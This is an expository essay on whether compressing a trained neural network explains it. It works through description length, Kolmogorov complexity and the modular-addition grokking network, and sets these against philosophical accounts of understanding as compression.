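# Explaining a trained neural network by compressing it

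## Trained networks, the functions they compute, and description length

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training runs the program on examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Engineers don't choose the individual values, and reading them seldom reveals how the network arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find that out. Many interpretability researchers look for a description of the network that is much shorter than its weights, which they offer as an explanation of what the network does. They measure length as in information theory, by the number of bits needed to write the description down.

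### What the weights determine

A neural network first turns its input, such as two integers, an image or a stretch of text, into lists of numbers. It then processes the lists in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, such as setting negative results to zero. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

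A network's input-output function is the complete list of possible inputs, each paired with the output the network gives for it. The weights determine this function, but different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight file but none of the outputs.

The input distribution is how often each input occurs. It is separate from what the network does with each input, and it determines how much an error counts in an average. Suppose a network adds two numbers between 0 and 112, and a description of it fails only when the first number is 0. If all pairs are equally common, the description is wrong less than 1% of the time. If half the pairs that users enter begin with 0, the same description of the same network is wrong half the time.

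Anyone who has a network's weights has the exact function it computes, since a computer can run the network on any input. But *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that naive reductionism fails because complete knowledge of a network's low-level components leaves its overall behaviour opaque. Running the network shows what it does on one input, while people usually want to know about many inputs at once, including ones nobody has tried. They may ask whether the network ever does a certain thing, or whether one rule lies behind a thousand correct answers. Testing every input is infeasible, since a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten pieces.

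Even small networks have this problem. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied a network that does modular arithmetic with about 11,856 parameters, few enough to list every weight and the full input-output map. Ootani still had to train the network repeatedly from different random starting points to find out how reliably it learns to generalise.

### Counting in bits

Suppose a sender, Alice, wants to pass a message to a receiver, Bob, and they have agreed on a code that gives each possible message its own string of bits. Identifying one of N equally likely messages takes log2(N) bits, which is one bit for a coin toss and about 6.82 bits for a whole number from 0 to 112. The fraction makes sense because Alice can encode many numbers together; a thousand of them take about 6,820 bits. When some messages are more likely than others, Alice saves bits on average by giving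 those messages shorter strings. The ideal length for a message of probability p is −log2(p) bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* why codes and probabilities are interchangeable. If no string in a code is the beginning of another, the string lengths define a probability distribution (strictly, one that may sum to less than one). Conversely, any distribution defines a code that is optimal to within one bit. A model that makes predictions can therefore also compress messages. If the model gives the right answer probability 0.99, a sender needs about 0.015 bits to communicate it. At probability one half the sender needs one bit, and at 1 in 113, the chance of guessing correctly among 113 possible answers, 6.82 bits.

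Bob needs the model too, and sending it costs something. The two-part code counts both costs:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D given M)

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model M that minimizes L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. A more detailed model is worth having only if it saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to the description of the model. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this version "crude" and refines it for practical use, partly because the result depends on the code chosen for M.

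Gauderis and colleagues apply the formula with the network's own function as the data and an explanation of that function as the model. The first term then measures how complicated the explanation is, and the second measures how many bits it takes to correct the explanation until it matches the network.

For the adding network, it takes 13.64 bits to identify one of the 12,769 possible pairs and 6.82 bits to give the right answer, so correcting each error in the explanation adds about 20.5 bits. Ten errors add 205 bits. At about 4,260 errors, a third of all pairs, the list of corrections is as long as a plain list of all the answers, so using the explanation no longer saves any bits.

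A two-part code requires an agreed set of models to choose from. Kolmogorov complexity is defined without that restriction, as the length of the shortest program of any kind that produces a given object. Yang and colleagues describe minimum description length as a practical approximation of it, which is needed because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including those still running, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop. The length of any program that produces the object is an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. The value also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant that does not grow with the object.

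Most objects have no short description, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits and each program describes only one object. Of all the possible tables that assign a number from 0 to 112 to each of the 12,769 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than the table itself. The addition table is one of the rare exceptions. A network that had memorised a random table would have no short, exact description.

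A lossless description, like a zip file, lets the receiver recover the object exactly. A lossy one, like a JPEG photograph, lets the receiver recover something close to it, and means little until we specify how to measure closeness and how much error to allow. The two-part code as a whole is lossless because it includes the corrections, but its first part alone is usually lossy. Gauderis and colleagues argue that for networks it makes sense to treat complexity and error separately. A scientist with noisy measurements has to trade fit against simplicity, but a trained network's function can be evaluated without noise. So they first fix a limit on the error, then look for the least complex account that stays within it.

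### One network at several lengths

The standard worked example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained on 30% of these and tested on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports that five networks trained with the same set-up all reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test pairs.

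The most direct way to describe such a network is to list its answers. Bob already knows the order of the pairs, so Alice sends only the 12,769 answers at 6.82 bits each, which takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

The weight file is far longer than the table. Nanda and colleagues do not state a total, but the dimensions they list add up to about 226,800 trained numbers. The hidden layer accounts for about 131,700 of them and the attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, for about 65,500. Most of the rest translate symbols into activations and back. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives about 220,000 for a near-identical network that adds modulo 97. At the usual 32 bits each, the file is about 7.3 million bits, over eighty times the length of the table. Rounding the weights would shorten it, but matching the table would require less than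 0.4 bits per weight.

The formula fits into twenty characters of Python, or 160 bits, and even a wordy English version needs no more than a few hundred bits.

| Description | What Alice sends | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | about 226,800 numbers at 32 bits | about 7,300,000 |
| Answer table | 12,769 answers at 6.82 bits | about 87,000 |
| Formula | `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` | 160 |

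All three give the same answers, but the longest is about 45,000 times as long as the shortest. The formula doesn't describe how the network adds. Networks can learn different procedures for this task, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes, so the formula may not explain any particular network.

Nanda and colleagues spent most of their paper extracting the network's procedure from weights they had from the start. They found a kind of clock arithmetic. The network turns each input number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. Its attention and hidden layers combine the two positions into the position for a + b, using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. For each candidate answer c, the final weights then compute the cosine of an angle proportional to a + b − c, which is largest when c is the right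 answer. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At a frequency of 14 turns per 113 steps, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

This account takes under a thousand bits when written as a program with its five frequencies and five coefficients. It is a lossy description of the logits, since the sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of their variance, but a lossless description of the answers on the test pairs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's own logits with the cosine formula, the average test loss (a −log p penalty, here in natural logarithms) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would have pushed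 that average above 7 × 10⁻⁵, so there were none.

They also tested the account by ablation, which means removing part of the network's computation and seeing whether the output changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines from the hidden layer's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of blind guessing. Four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points, also used circles, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies. A description of one network at this level of detail is therefore wrong about the others, even though all five compute the same sums.

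### Compressing the training data is a different problem

Older work on neural networks and description length is about whether a network compresses its training data, a question easily confused with the one about explanation. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) traces the idea back to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993. In the paper's version, Alice and Bob both have the inputs, for example 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the labels identifying the digit in each image. Sending the labels uncompressed takes 199,000 bits. The question is whether she can use a trained network to send them in fewer.

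Sending the weights at 32 bits each takes far more bits than sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier put the size of the weights at more than 8.6 million bits for the digits, and at more than 428 million for a set of 50,000 small photographs whose labels take only 166,000. The adding network's weights take 7.3 million bits, while the answers to its 3,830 training pairs take about 26,000.

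Another protocol avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob start from identical untrained networks. Alice sends the first few labels plainly, and both train on those. She encodes the next batch using the probabilities that the partly trained network gives, both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. With this method, called the prequential code, Blier and Ollivier compressed the digit labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their length when sent plainly, and the photograph labels to 45,300 bits, or 27%. Networks can also fit labels assigned at random, but no code can shorten those. Yang and colleagues measured how many more bits the prequential code uses than the fully trained network would need for the same labels. On two standard image collections, this excess has a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and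 on new data.

These results about learning concern why a network with millions of weights does well on examples outside its training data. Good performance doesn't establish that anyone can describe the network briefly. Explaining a network instead means describing the function it computes, including its mistakes.

After 5,000 training passes, the adding network has memorised its 3,830 training pairs but still gets most of the others wrong. The formula (a + b) mod 113 describes the training data perfectly in 160 bits, but it is useless as a description of the network at that point. If the network misses even half of the 8,939 pairs outside the training set, listing the corrections to the formula takes more bits than the full answer table.

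## The claim that understanding is compression

The belief that a short description of something explains it is older than neural networks. Philosophers of science came to it when they asked why a good theory helps people understand more even though it also gives them more to learn.

### Many facts from a few

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that a good theory reduces the number of facts people simply have to accept. His example was the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists once had separate laws for how a gas's pressure varies with its volume and temperature, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. The kinetic theory treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules and derives all of these laws, approximately, from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also cover planets and falling stones. The laws of mechanics may be just as puzzling as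 the old gas laws, but there are fewer of them to accept.

Friedman needed a way to count facts, but any two laws can be joined with "and" and called one law. He proposed a rule for deciding which laws are independent, but Philip Kitcher showed that it didn't work. Kitcher's own account, from the 1980s, counts patterns of argument instead. A pattern is a template for deriving conclusions. For example, students of Newtonian mechanics repeatedly list the forces on a body, add them up, set the total equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the path. Kitcher held that the best explanations derive as many accepted facts as possible from as few patterns as possible. He also required the patterns to be strict, because otherwise every fact could be derived from the single pattern "God wanted it so".

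Unlike Friedman and Kitcher, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, measured theories in bits. He treated a scientific theory as a program that computes the observations, so a theory as long as the observations explains nothing. His slogan was that comprehension is compression. The physicist Paul Davies, in a passage that appears in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019), likewise said that scientists' job is to compress their data. For example, with Newton's laws and the planets' positions and velocities at one moment, an astronomer can work out their positions at every other moment. Davies also wanted the compression to express the causal links involved, which is an extra demand because the shortest program for a set of data need not follow the causes that produced the data.

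Daniel Dennett put description length to a different use in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he asked when a pattern exists at all. He showed the same design of alternating black and white blocks in six frames of 900 dots each, with random noise ranging from 1% to 50%. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the design and then a list of the dots that depart from it. If a share q of the dots is wrong, an efficient code for the list needs about 900 × H(q) bits, where

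H(q) = −q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

The corrections take 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. If stating the design takes 50 bits, sending it saves bits in all three cases. At 50% noise the corrections alone take 900 bits, as many as the raw listing, so the design doesn't help. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

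Dennett wanted to defend talk of beliefs and desires, which lets people predict each other's behaviour without knowing anything about neurons. He accepted that two observers might see different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other detailed with few, and that both patterns could be real. The formula (a + b) mod 113 passes his test for the adding network's answers, and the clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues found passes it for the logits. But showing that a pattern is real doesn't show that a person who knows it understands what produced the data.

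### Whether data can be compressed at all

McAllister's *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) rejects a premise that Chaitin and Davies share. McAllister argues that every measurement depends partly on perturbations, which are causes that follow no pattern. He concludes that no program shorter than a real data set can reproduce it exactly.

Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied that this is a mistake, offering theoretical arguments and evidence that empirical data do compress. They used minimum message length, which is closely related to minimum description length. Under it, the theory that compresses the data best is also the most probable given the data. McAllister (2005) answered them in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*.

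A simple calculation favours McAllister's critics. Suppose an astronomer records 1,000 positions at 20 bits each, and Newton's laws predict the first 15 bits of each while air turbulence and the instrument determine the last five. The record shrinks from 20,000 bits to 5,000, plus the length of the laws and the starting positions. McAllister is right that no theory will shorten the 5,000 bits and that perturbations affect every data point. But his conclusion follows only if they affect every digit, as in Dennett's frame with 50% noise.

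A trained network's outputs contain no measurement error, but like measured data, they can be split into a pattern and a remainder. Reproducing the adding network's exact logits would require corrections for whatever the five cosines miss, and those corrections may not have a short description.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) turns the idea that understanding is compression into a philosophical account. Wilkenfeld starts with a student who has just crammed for a logic exam. The student might be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher never memorised. The teacher knows a smaller set of basic facts, rules and heuristics, and can rebuild the derivation from them. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding means having such a kernel and being able to work out the rest from it.

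By his definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she has an accurate representation of it with a shorter description length, and a process for using that representation to generate more information of a kind useful in that context. Some of this information must be about which information is relevant.

Each clause handles particular cases. The object can be anything, such as an event, a person, a painting or a proof. The context matters because a professor who counts as understanding logic when the question is who passes the course may not count when a university is choosing between him and the great logician Alfred Tarski. The representation needs an accompanying process because a logician who remembers the rules of a system but forgets how to do proofs by induction will soon be stuck. The information must be of a useful kind, so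 being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't count. Wilkenfeld says "kind" so that a person gets credit for being able to answer more causal questions, for example, even if nobody needs the answers. Information about relevance is included because someone who produces many facts but can't tell which ones matter seems to understand less than someone who can.

He is less committed to the word "accurate". He has argued elsewhere that accuracy improves understanding, but he would drop the requirement if convinced that false theories can provide understanding. A limit on false output would still be necessary. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so without that limit a single contradiction would be the shortest and most productive representation possible.

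Wilkenfeld measures description length with the crude two-part code. To understand the proof that a logical system is sound (that it proves only what follows from the premises), a person remembers the strategy of the proof and the rules of the system, and fills in the rest. Wilkenfeld contrasts this with a fellow student who memorised an entire soundness proof to save time in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step. In another example, a few principles of supply and demand from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* let someone predict what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, without remembering much about how society is organised.

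### Objections and replies

One objection is that some compression doesn't aid understanding. A computer can shorten a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but a person who memorised the repeats would understand the proof no better. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is about people, who don't and mostly can't store proofs that way. He also thinks odd compressions sometimes help, as when a viewer of Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* knows that the next patch of paint is probably blue.

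This reply ties description length to the human mind, as does Wilkenfeld's way of distinguishing his view from Friedman's and Kitcher's. Paul Humphreys had objected to their views that a logic built on a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), is more unified than ordinary logic but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld says that most people learn the Sheffer system by brute memorisation, so it isn't compression. An account with fewer symbols on paper can therefore be longer in someone's head, and counting the bits in a file won't show whether it is.

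Another objection is that a person can understand an event by knowing one fact. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long, and there is nothing there to compress. He answers that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife has sat through such meetings, so she can say more about why they overrun and how he probably felt, and she understands his lateness better. This is plausible, but she generates the extra information from a much larger store of experience. The definition clearly favours her only if her general knowledge of meetings isn't counted as part of the information she starts from.

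One commentator suggested that only usefulness mattered, and that useful knowledge would serve just as well as compression. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding involves applying what one has to new cases, so the ratio of new information to stored information must matter, and caring about that ratio means caring about compression. But the ratio and the two-part total can rank accounts differently. A 20-bit rule that yields 2,000 bits has a ratio of 100 and saves 1,980 bits. A 1,000-bit account that reproduces the adding network's 87,000-bit answer table has a lower ratio, 87, but saves 86,000 bits. Wilkenfeld doesn't say how to compare two people when one produces more information and the other stores less.

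People also object that science often makes things more complicated, as when it replaces a simple theory of heat with an intricate one about the motion of molecules. Wilkenfeld replies by considering the smallest mental state that suffices for understanding a complicated thing. If that state fits in a person's mind, it is simpler than the thing, and if it doesn't, it can't be what people mean when they say that she understands. Most people who understand heat couldn't state the theorems of statistical mechanics, but they have a general picture of molecules in random motion and some ability to recover the details.

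A scientist's understanding of her own theory is harder to judge when she needs a computer to derive its predictions. Wilkenfeld gives her credit for knowing what kind of result to expect, knowing the theory well enough to set up the calculation, and remembering the result. He gives almost no credit to someone who only knows which button starts the program. Having a network's weights and a computer to run them on puts a person in the same position.

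Suppose 22 measurements scatter around a quadratic curve, which has three coefficients. A tenth-degree polynomial, which has eleven, can fit the points more closely but be further off elsewhere. Wilkenfeld concedes that for someone who wants to understand only those 22 points, the polynomial gives more understanding than the quadratic together with a list of 22 errors. The quadratic gives more understanding only when the aim includes other data from the same source. He may be conceding too much, since an eleven-coefficient curve will usually miss some of the 22 points too, and the two-part code has to record those errors as well. But the best account does depend on the aim, and this is also true for networks. An account that is best for the prompts a researcher tested may not be best for the inputs the network receives later.

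Finally, the definition doesn't mention causes. Wilkenfeld grants that knowing causes usually helps, because a causal claim covers many cases at once. But he doesn't think it is required, since mathematics has no causes and people still understand proofs. He also thinks that part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is grasping that it set off the First World War, which is an effect of the assassination rather than a cause. He says he couldn't remember who Ferdinand was, but inferred from the war that Ferdinand must have been important and his killers foreign.

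### Structure as well as length

Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, accepts that compression matters and adds a condition on the form of what a person stores. On his account, a person understands something only if a graph, meaning a set of points with links between them, can model the content of her mental state and she can manipulate that graph. The points and links can stand for anything, such as causes and effects, steps in an argument or places on a map. Her internal graph compresses its target, and she may compress the graph further.

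He illustrates the compression with a method that Navlakha and colleagues devised in 2008. Take four points a, b, c and d, with links a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. We can record the graph as a list of the four links, or as a general statement, "every point links to every other", with two corrections that remove a–d and b–d. The summary saves little with four points, but with 100 points and the same two links missing, the list would have 4,948 entries, while the summary would still need only one statement and two corrections. This is the two-part code again, with the summary as the hypothesis and the corrections as the data given the hypothesis.

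Several of his points count against the view that understanding is only compression. He criticises earlier work on compression and understanding for not separating compressing from summarising. A summary keeps the features that interest someone, so its quality depends on the task, and a representation with fewer bits can serve a task worse. He also suggests that, other things equal, a person whose graph has more connections might understand more, and that such properties could sometimes matter more than compression.

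He borrows an example from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner. Two robots have the same facts about a subject, but Alpha stores them as a list and Beta stores them with explicit links between them. Gardiner thinks Beta is better off. The links take up space, so Beta seems to understand more with a longer representation. Wilkenfeld could answer that the links let Beta work out things that Alpha can't, so its representation is longer but also produces more. The example would count against Wilkenfeld only if Alpha could produce every answer that Beta can.

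Morales Carbonell also points out that nobody can measure how much a mental representation leaves out, because that would require a complete description of the target to compare it with. He instead compares fuller representations with sparser ones. Neural networks are unusual here because the weight file is a complete description of the target.

### How interpretability researchers use the idea

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite Wilkenfeld for the link between compression and comprehension, and write that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. They want grounds for preferring one explanation to another because two groups of researchers had analysed how networks learn the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that looked valid but contradicted each other.

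They first require any mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then list explanatory virtues drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science, defining these virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. In the table, E is the explanation and x is the data it was fitted to.

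| Virtue | How Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the probability of x given E |
| Precision | how narrow E's predictions are: the average log-probability of the data if E is true |
| Descriptiveness | the log-probabilities of the single data points, added up |
| Co-explanation | log-probability of x as a whole, minus descriptiveness |
| Power and unification | the same split applied to precision, so to what E predicts and not to what anyone observed |
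| Prior | the probability of E given background theory |
| Fruitfulness | the probability E gives to data that were unavailable when someone devised it |
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | the number of entities in E, its length in bits, or its Kolmogorov complexity |
| Falsifiability | E makes testable predictions |
| Hard-to-varyness | no small edit to E improves log-accuracy minus complexity |
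| Lawfulness | E appeals to general laws or principles about networks |

Co-explanation expresses Friedman's idea in bits. Suppose someone explains ten coin tosses, all heads, by saying that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. The explanation gives each toss a probability of one half, so encoding the tosses separately takes ten bits. It also gives the whole run of ten heads a probability of one half, so encoding them together takes one bit. Treating the tosses as instances of one fact therefore saves nine bits.

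Hard-to-varyness comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who held that people can too easily adjust a bad explanation to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with the function

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is accuracy and k(E) is a measure of complexity. If k is the length of E in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed. Minus log Acc(E) is the cost of the data given the explanation, and k(E) is the cost of the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary, then, when no small edit makes the total code shorter. For the adding network, a special clause that repairs one wrong answer takes about 20 bits to write and saves about 20 bits of correction, so it brings no gain. A clause that repairs fifty answers does.

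Different measures of simplicity can favor different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "parsimony" to mean counting entities. By that measure, the adding network's answer table would score one, if the table counts as a single entity, and the clock procedure would score at least five, one for each frequency. But the table takes 87,000 bits and the procedure under a thousand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn about this weakness of parsimony, give it only partial credit in their scoring scheme, and say that finding the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

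They test the list on what they call the straightforward explanation, which is the complete record of the network's computation on an input. It satisfies all the conditions for a valid explanation and is perfectly accurate, but they judge it a poor one because it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately, and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since small changes to single weights usually make little difference to performance. Gauderis and colleagues criticize naive reductionism on much the same grounds.

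Unlike Wilkenfeld, who describes something in a person's head, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess explanations independently of who reads them. This makes measurement practical, because nobody can count the bits in a person's memory, but it also removes Wilkenfeld's defence against useless compressions, which depended on what people can store. Their causal and realist conditions, which Wilkenfeld doesn't impose, partly make up for this. They also measure an explanation's length relative to background theory, so what a reader already knows doesn't add to the length, much as Wilkenfeld's comparison of his wife and daughter requires.

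### Four claims of different strength

People who connect understanding with compression may mean that compression is understanding, that understanding requires compression, that compression is evidence of a good explanation, or that it is a sensible rule for choosing between explanations. These four claims need different support, and a case that refutes one may not refute the others.

Chaitin's slogan is that understanding is compression. Wilkenfeld defends a qualified form of this claim, which covers accurate and useful representations that a person holds. A single good counterexample would refute the qualified claim. It could be two people whose representations are equally short, accurate and productive, one of whom understands better, or a person who meets every condition and understands nothing. Short derivations that run from an effect back to its cause are well-known candidate counterexamples.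 Without Wilkenfeld's qualifications, the claim is much easier to refute. If compression in bits were enough, a small network trained to copy a large one's answers would amount to an understanding of the large one.

Wilkenfeld's dilemma supports the claim that understanding requires compression, but only for things too complicated to hold in mind all at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this claim, writing that it is difficult to have a good explanation without simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness. Someone who understood a thing through an account as long as the thing itself would be a counterexample. Wilkenfeld's daughter comes close to being one, and he avoids the problem by speaking only of more and less understanding. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti give five conditions necessary for understanding a phenomenon to the highest degree: accurate representation,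 intelligibility, truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. They don't include brevity, though it might help make an account intelligible.

If understanding requires compression, nobody can understand a network that has memorised a random table, because it has no short exact description. Yet a researcher who has established that the network memorised a random table seems to know the most important thing about it. A defender could reply that further facts follow from this knowledge, for example that the network will do no better than chance on pairs it has never seen. In that case the researcher has compressed the network's general behaviour, but the individual answers are no better understood than before.

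The evidential claim is that, among accounts that fit equally well, the shorter one is more likely to be right. Twardy, Gardner and Dowe hold it, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who count simplicity among the properties that indicate truth. The argument for it comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an explanation given the data is proportional to P(E) × P(x given E). Taking minus the logarithm of each factor gives

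−log2 P(E) − log2 P(x given E)

which is the two-part code length if the code for explanations gives E a length of −log2 P(E). The explanation with the shortest total is therefore the most probable one. The proof depends on that condition, which says that the code must give short strings to explanations that were plausible to begin with. With a code that gives short strings to implausible explanations, the shortest total need not belong to the most probable one.

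One counterexample can't refute a claim about probability. Refuting it would take many cases in which short accounts failed new tests as often as longer ones that fit the data equally well. Researchers can look for such cases in networks by testing accounts with ablation. The adding network shows why these tests are needed. The formula (a + b) mod 113 is shorter than the clock procedure, but its brevity is evidence about the mechanism only if the data to be explained include what happens inside the network.

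The rule for choosing between accounts commits people to the least. Someone can follow the minimum description length principle while believing that none of the available hypotheses is true, and Wilkenfeld mentions this neutrality as an advantage. Gauderis and colleagues follow such a rule, with a fixed limit on error. Since a rule isn't true or false, critics have to show that it picks accounts that serve people badly.

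Morales Carbonell gives a small example of this. A graph of 1,000 points with ten links each takes a million bits to store as a grid with one cell for every pair of points, and about 100,000 bits as a list of each point's neighbours. Both contain the same information, but to find out whether two points are linked, a reader can look at one cell of the grid, whereas the list requires searching through a point's neighbours. The shortest-description rule picks the list regardless of which questions the reader will ask.

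## Stating what is compressed and in what language

Choosing the shortest description makes sense only if all the descriptions are of the same thing and in the same language. The adding network's answer table and its weight file describe different things. The formula (a + b) mod 113 takes 160 bits because Python already has symbols for addition and remainders, and a language without them would need a longer program.

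### What the account has to reproduce

If the target is the input-output function, an account only has to give the network's answers. Gauderis and colleagues treat this function as fixed and the model's internal structure as something an interpreter may rearrange. They borrow the split from the logician Robert Kowalski, who separated what a program computes from how it runs. As they note, the drawback is that two models get the same explanation if they implement the same function by different mechanisms. For the adding network, that explanation is the formula, which leaves out the five frequencies. Leaving out the mechanism may not matter when there are few enough inputs to check them all. But nobody can check a language model on all its inputs, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few ways to predict its answers to new ones.

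Another target is the activations. Researchers often describe these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For each input, the description lists which entries are active and how strongly. It records the result of each step but not how the network gets from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues cite an extreme case from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, who constructed an encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into an internal representation) that memorises the answer to every training input. The encoder still looks highly compressed by a common measure, which counts only the information that the representation carries about the input. The measure ignores the weights, where the memorised answers are stored.

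An account also gets longer when it has to include where in the activations something happens. Describing the clock procedure takes under a thousand bits, but that doesn't include the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines. The hidden layer computes 512 numbers for each input, so each direction is a list of 512 numbers. At 8 bits per number, all ten directions take about 41,000 bits.

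A description of the weights leaves nothing out, but it has to include details that don't affect any answer. The adding network's 512 hidden units could be in any order, and recording their order takes log2(512!), or about 3,900 bits, which is several times the length of the clock procedure. A list of weights also doesn't show which ones matter for a given input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to get closer to describing the computation on one input. They use parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into a sum of simple parts, and aim for as few parts as possible to be needed on each input. They say they ultimately want a short description of the steps from input to output, and that a short description of the weights used is "merely a proxy measure" for it. They have no reason to think their way of penalising complicated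 parts is the best one, and they lack a general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

The proxy can be far off. Suppose one matrix sends a scaled copy of a single number to each of 512 hidden units, and another adds their outputs into a single number. Each matrix is the product of one column and one row, the simplest kind of matrix and the kind Bushnaq and colleagues use for their parts. But each unit can switch on at a different threshold, so together the units can trace almost any curve with up to 512 bends. Someone who knows that the model used two simple parts still has to work out the curve.

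Short accounts of single inputs also need not add up to a short account of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate simple part for every training input, which gives the right output on that input and plays no role on any other. Each input needs only one part, but the collection is a lookup table of the training data that someone could build without looking inside the network. The account is no longer short once it has to include descriptions of the parts themselves, since a million inputs would need a million parts. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such decompositions by requiring that the model still work when they remove any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need.

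The target can also lie between the whole function and a single weight. Gauderis and colleagues point out that an account that must match each component separately can't capture a regularity spread over several components. An account that must match only the final output can capture it, but its parts need not correspond to anything in the original network, so a claim about a particular layer needs separate evidence.

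### The constant in the invariance theorem

The invariance theorem, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state for Kolmogorov complexity, limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x in each language. The proof is short. A programmer can write, in one language, a translator that runs programs from the other. Putting the translator in front of any program makes it run in the new language, so no object costs more than the length of the translator on top of its old length. The translator depends on the languages and not on x.

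The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but the accounts that people read are short. Suppose the translators take 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. Changing the language could then lengthen one account by 16,000 bits and shorten another by as much, so the theorem guarantees that their order stays the same only if their lengths differ by more than 32,000 bits. The adding network's weight file and answer table differ by over 7 million bits, so their order is the same in either language. A page of 3,000 characters is only 24,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of any two accounts that each fit on a page, such as the formula and the clock procedure.

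A dishonest choice of language can even give a random table a short description. Suppose a network has memorised a random table of 87,000 bits. One could define a language in which the single-bit program 0 prints this table and every other program is a 1 followed by ordinary Python. The network's function then has a one-bit description, while descriptions of everything else are only one bit longer than in Python. The theorem still holds, but with a constant of about 87,000 bits. To prevent this, researchers have to choose the language before looking at the network.

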